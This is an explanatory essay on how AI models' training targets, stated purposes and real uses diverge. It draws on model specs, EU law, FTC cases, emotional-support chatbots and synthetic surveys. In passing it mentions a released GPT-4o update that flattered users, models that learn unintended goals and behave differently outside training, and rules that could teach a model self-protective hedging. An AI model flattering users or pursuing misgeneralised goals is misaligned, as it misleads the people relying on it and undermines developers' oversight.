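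*Building Trust* (2024) proposes that model cards also explain how to use a model and how well it works, and list known problems that the builder won't fix. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still has the original three parts. Builders use it to state whether they made the model for specific tasks or as a general-purpose tool, and those who choose "general-purpose" rule out very few uses.

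OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out "intended behavior", and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) warns that this is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". The company usually describes behaviour that it hopes to achieve within about three months. It gives four reasons why its models fall short:

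- Training may lag behind changes to the Spec.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec.
- No training process can cover every situation.
- A model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently elsewhere, as the CoinRun agent did.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith make a similar distinction. They describe Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, warn that Claude may not always live up to them, and promise openness about the differences, for example in system cards, the longer reports that accompany new models. Neither the constitution nor the Model Spec is evidence of what a model does. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, for instance, but OpenAI still released the flattering GPT-4o update.

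OpenAI has measured the difference for some of its models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test with 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer counts as compliant if its median grade is 6 or 7.

| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
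| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The model that graded the answers also scored highest, which calls for some caution because judge models may favour their own answers. Its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking could also be chance. The results also don't mean that 11 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's everyday answers broke the Spec, since the prompts don't reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters. Guo and Wolfe point this out, and add that the prompts are simple, text-only and not designed to trick the model.

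Outsiders need evidence like this because a company could answer public criticism by changing its specification and not its model, a risk that GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* raises. *SpecEval* gives outsiders a way to check. It generates prompts from a company's specification and uses the company's own models to judge the answers its model gives. If the judge finds that the model broke a rule, there is a flaw in the model, the judge or the wording of the rule. A finding that the model complied is weaker evidence, since the model and the judge may misinterpret the rule in the same way.

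### Purpose in the EU's AI Act

Under European law, a provider's description of its AI system helps determine the provider's legal duties. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and offers it under its own name. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The law therefore counts only the intentions that the provider has expressed, whether in a sales brochure or in the manual.

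The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or predictable interaction with other systems. The user need not be doing anything wrong, so the definition could cover someone who trusts a tool slightly more than its instructions recommend.

These definitions matter most for high-risk systems, which have to meet requirements such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company with a general-purpose assistant could not avoid the requirements by excluding those uses in its terms of service if its marketing promoted them. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude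 high-risk uses, the guidelines would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

Under Article 25, a company that repurposes someone else's system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids the use of its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but somebody at another company uses it to screen CVs anyway. That company could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

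The original provider normally has to help the new one by sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and by giving it access for testing. But it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In the Copilot example, the company that screens CVs would have to meet all the duties without any right to Microsoft's help. This is reasonable between the two companies, because Microsoft forbade the use, but the applicants would be better off if the screening company knew the system's faults.

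Most of these rules don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

Some other duties already apply. FEDIL's *AI Act update* notes that the transparency rules in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Under these rules, people must be made aware when they are talking to an AI, but need not be told what its builder designed it for. The Act also requires most builders of general-purpose models to document what they designed the model to optimise for. That document goes to regulators on request rather than to the public, and can describe only the builder's design, not what the model learned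 to pursue.

### Off-label use in American medicine

American doctors have long prescribed drugs for uses beyond those they were approved for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses, which appear on its label, but doctors may legally prescribe it for others, which is called off-label prescribing. The FDA regulates medical products but not the practice of medicine, and a 1997 law expressly protects doctors' freedom to use medical devices off-label too.

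Manufacturers have less freedom than doctors. The FDA determines a product's intended use from the maker's "objective intent", which it can infer from labels, advertising, the product's design and how the company sells it. A company can therefore break the law by promoting an unapproved use. But under rules from 2021, the FDA does not treat a use as intended solely because the company knows that doctors prescribe the product for it. Companies may also give doctors sound scientific information about unapproved uses, and in 2012 a federal appeals court overturned on free-speech grounds a sales representative's conviction for off-label promotion.

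Off-label prescribing can be good medicine, especially for children and people with rare diseases, for whom companies run few trials. It can also lack good evidence. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that 21 percent of the use of common drugs in American doctors' offices in 2001 was off-label, and that 73 percent of this had little or no scientific support.

The comparison with AI is useful up to a point. A doctor who prescribes off-label knows the patient, can read the research and is answerable for mistakes. A hospital that repurposes a language model could provide the same protection if its staff checked the evidence and the results. Someone who turns to a chatbot alone has no one to provide that protection, so doctors' legal freedom to prescribe off-label is a poor argument for leaving that use of chatbots untested.

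### Claims that nobody had tested

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, acts against deceptive claims. A company needs reasonable evidence for a claim about a product's performance before making it, so the FTC can act against a company that never tested its claim, even if the claim might have turned out to be true.

DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and hired no lawyers to check its legal features. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may no longer claim that its service can replace a professional's unless it has evidence.

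Workado's case is closer to use beyond design. The company claimed that its detector could tell AI-generated text from human writing with over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text, according to the Federal Register (2025). But the FTC found that Workado had trained it almost entirely on academic writing, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Independent testing found it was 53 percent accurate on general text, the National Law Review reports. If the detector is equally accurate on human and AI writing, a teacher who ran 100 human-written essays through it would expect it to wrongly flag two at the advertised accuracy and 47 at the measured accuracy. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without "competent and reliable evidence".

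The FTC also settled with Evolv over its AI security screening, and with IntelliVision over claims that its facial recognition was free of gender and racial bias. In March 2026 it settled with Air AI, which it had accused of misleading small businesses about how much they could earn. According to DLA Piper (2026), orders proposed in May in the FTC's case against CMG would forbid misrepresentations about an advertising service, including how it collects voice data.

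Most of these cases ended in settlements, so they are better evidence of what the FTC will pursue than of what a court would decide. The payments can be small. Air AI's settlement included an $18 million judgment, but its operators couldn't afford it and will pay $50,000, according to CFO Dive. The restrictions on future claims probably matter more, but they do little about a builder that makes no claims and lets people draw their own conclusions, although the FTC can treat a misleading omission as deceptive.

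### Chatbots as emotional support

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) points out that general-purpose language models were not originally designed for emotional support. People use them for it anyway. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) studied people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns. People with such concerns may confide in a chatbot they already use for writing or everyday questions, without ever choosing a mental health product.

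The best evidence that chatbots can help with mental health comes from systems built for that purpose, such as Therabot, a language model that experts helped to train. In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults to Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores, measured from 0 to 27, had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. This is good evidence that Therabot helped, but the trial didn't test whether it was better than a therapist or an ordinary chatbot. People also use digital tools much less in everyday life than in trials.

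*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year as they used another specialised model. Such a long follow-up can reveal problems that a four-week trial would miss. But people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway, and without a randomly assigned comparison group, a study can't easily separate that improvement from the chatbot's effect.

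None of this evidence carries over to a general chatbot, which has different training and safeguards. The evidence on general chatbots mostly concerns the quality of their replies. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) rated models' replies for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness:

| Model | Type | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | General | 4.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General | 4.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 4.59 |
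| Simpsybot | Specialised | 3.39 |
| PsycoLLM | Specialised | 3.23 |
| SoulChat2 | Specialised | 3.14 |

These figures suggest that a specialised label guarantees little. They don't justify an advertiser claiming that ordinary chatbots are better than mental health tools, because the test rated replies and did not follow patients, and a reply can seem empathetic while making someone worse.

Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. This is a reason for more research, but it doesn't prove harm, because lonely people may use chatbots more and the study had no group without a chatbot.

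Emotional support is also now partly within the design. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 update, guided by mental health experts, that trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress and direct people to crisis services. Later that month OpenAI added guidance on delusions and mania to the Model Spec, along with a section that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant. But a builder can train a model to respond safely to distress without designing a treatment, and even if the model followed this guidance, that would not show that users recover.

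An honest description from a builder in this position might read:

> This is a general-purpose assistant. We trained it to predict text, then to write answers that people and automatic checks rate highly. We also trained it to recognise signs of distress and suggest crisis services. We have not tested whether talking to it relieves depression or anxiety, or how relying on it for months affects people. Trials of specialised mental health chatbots do not show that this assistant works.

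A builder shouldn't just train the model to repeat a warning in every emotional conversation. Based on their current understanding of how training generalises, Askell and Carlsmith worry that a rule such as always recommending professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, could teach Claude to care more about covering itself than about the person. A warning that appears every time is also easy to ignore when it matters.

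The law leaves much of this use unregulated. Emotional support is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. In Europe and the United States, software generally counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating depression. A company that never claims a medical purpose may therefore avoid the strictest rules, even if many depressed people use its product.

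### Language models as survey respondents

Some researchers and companies now survey language models instead of people. They give a model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old nurse who votes for a certain party, and ask it to answer as that person would. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions produces results that look like survey data.

The idea has some basis, since predicting text well requires some knowledge of what different people think. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews earlier work in which Argyle and colleagues reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys this way. Bisbee and colleagues later found that models can misrepresent how opinions vary within a population, and other researchers found that the order and labels of the options affect the models' answers. Training on text also gives the most weight to people who write a lot, and later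 training rewards answers that raters like, which may differ from those a given voter would give.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested whether models preserve the patterns that make survey data useful, such as how answers vary, how they relate to each other and how they differ between groups. They combined these in one similarity score:

| Source of the answers | Similarity to human survey data |
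|---|---|
| Best language model | 0.81 |
| Statistical model with no language model | 0.82 |
| Real answers from the same 100 people | 0.89 |

The statistical model, a Gaussian copula, generates answers with roughly the same spread and correlations as real ones. It is fitted to other respondents' answers and has no information about what the questions mean. On this measure, anyone who already has such data therefore gains little from using the best language model. The comparison is less damaging to the language model when no human data exist, because the copula would have nothing to be fitted to, but then nobody could check the language model's answers.

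The language models got the direction of most relationships right, and changing the job or education in a description shifted the answers much as those differences do between real groups. But the models used too little of the response scale. For 10 of the 37 models, answers to a questionnaire about engagement at work matched the human pattern no better than they might by chance if the questions were shuffled.

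Accuracy also depends heavily on the subject. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, 2026) tested three open models on a 2024 election survey in Taiwan. The models received a person's answers to some questions and had to predict their answers to others. They were right 52 percent of the time, within six points of a conventional statistical model trained on people from the same population. But accuracy ranged from 67 percent on partisan attitudes to 23 percent on sovereignty, a central issue in Taiwanese politics. The average would badly mislead a client who wanted to know about sovereignty.

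Adding more synthetic respondents doesn't fix this. If a survey estimates the share of people who support a policy, its expected squared error has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + p(1 − p)/n

Here p is the share of supporters among the respondents that the survey draws on, and n is the number of respondents. Suppose that half of the public supports the policy, but the model's answers settle at 58 percent. The square root of the formula gives the typical error:

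| Survey | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 100 people chosen at random, who all reply | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 synthetic respondents | 8.2 points |
| 1,000,000 synthetic respondents | 8.0 points |

The eight-point bias is invented, and real surveys are also biased because many people refuse to take part. But a conventional margin of error covers only the second part of the formula. With a million synthetic respondents, the margin would be about a tenth of a point, so the result would look extremely precise despite being eight points off.

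An honest report on a synthetic survey would call the results model predictions and state that nobody answered the questions. It would name the model and the date, and give the model's error against real answers on the same subject. Calling the outputs "respondents" is misleading, and so is reporting a sample size of 10,000. If they are described honestly, synthetic answers could still be useful for trying out a questionnaire before people see it, but they shouldn't appear in a newspaper as what voters think.

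### Four norms and their legal status

Four norms would prevent most of the misleading descriptions in these cases:

1. **Name the training target, the intended purpose and the actual use separately.** In a synthetic survey, these might be predicting text and pleasing raters, general assistance, and estimating public opinion. A phrase like "AI respondent" hides the differences between them.
2. **Say what somebody tested, on whom and when.** The version matters because products change under the same name. OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, for example, so an earlier test of its tone might no longer apply.
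3. **Claim no more than the test shows.** Ratings of a chatbot's replies support a claim about its replies. A claim about recovery needs evidence about patients.
4. **Tell the people affected about a change of use.** A job applicant or the reader of a poll did not choose the tool and has no reason to look for its model card.

Workado's claim of over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text fails the first three. Rewritten from the FTC's findings, it might say:

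> We trained this detector almost entirely on academic writing, to label passages as human or AI-generated, but we sell it for checking any kind of text. In independent testing on general text, it was right 53 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for a coin toss. It should not be used to accuse anyone. Users who check people's work with it should tell them so, and tell them how often it is wrong.

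A complete version would also give the date of the test, the number of passages and the rate of false accusations. Few people would buy the product after reading this, because the evidence did not support selling the detector for general text.

Only parts of these norms are law in December 2026:

| Norm | Law | Professional custom | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate target, purpose and use | Most builders of general-purpose models in the EU must document what they designed the model to optimise for | Model cards state intended uses | Show users all three |
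| Report the tests | The EU will require this for high-risk systems, from December 2027 for Annex III uses | Model cards and system cards give results | Retest after each important change, and test common unplanned uses |
| Limit the claim to the evidence | US law requires evidence for claims about performance | Researchers state the limits of their results | State the main limit next to the claim |
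| Disclose a change of use | From December 2027, people in the EU must be told when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them | No general custom | Disclose any change that could seriously affect someone |

### Do disclaimers help?

Few people read disclaimers. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Chatbot users are unlikely to read a warning buried in a model card any more often.

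There is good reason not to rely on descriptions for safety, but users aren't their only readers. A hospital's purchasing department can compare a description with its own needs, and the FTC can compare it with the company's evidence. A builder can also put information where people will see it. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and a model that follows such guidance could mention a limit when it matters. The builder would have to test these warnings too, since a model can be wrong about its own limits. Safeguards for someone in a crisis still have to work even if that person reads nothing.

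Disclaimers can also shift blame to users. The Falcon card shows how easily a builder can do this, and Article 25 gives builders a reason to, because those that clearly ban high-risk use don't have to share what they know. The Commission's draft guidelines would limit this tactic, because a ban wouldn't count if the company's own marketing contradicted it. That principle seems sensible outside Europe too. Responsibility should also depend on who could have found the fault. An employee who pastes CVs into a chatbot can't test it for bias, but the employer can, and the builder can probably do so more cheaply.

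The most serious objection concerns builders that profit from a use they officially don't support. A company can collect subscriptions from people who talk to its chatbot every night and still say that the chatbot isn't a therapist. The FDA's rule that knowledge alone doesn't make a use intended was written for products that reach patients through doctors, so it doesn't clearly excuse the company. A chatbot company deals with its users directly and can often learn, at least in aggregate, what they use the chatbot for. Once the company knows that many people depend on a risky use, an accurate disclaimer isn't enough. The company should test the use, make it safer or discourage it effectively, and publish which of these it has done.

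No general law requires this, and a badly designed one could do harm. If the duty covered only the uses builders knew about, they would have a reason not to study how people use their models. The AI Act's standard of what is reasonably foreseeable avoids this, because a builder can't escape it by not looking. A strict duty might also lead builders to make their chatbots refuse every conversation about distress. Some people would then find better help, but others would have nobody to talk to, so a company that chose refusal should have to test its effects too.
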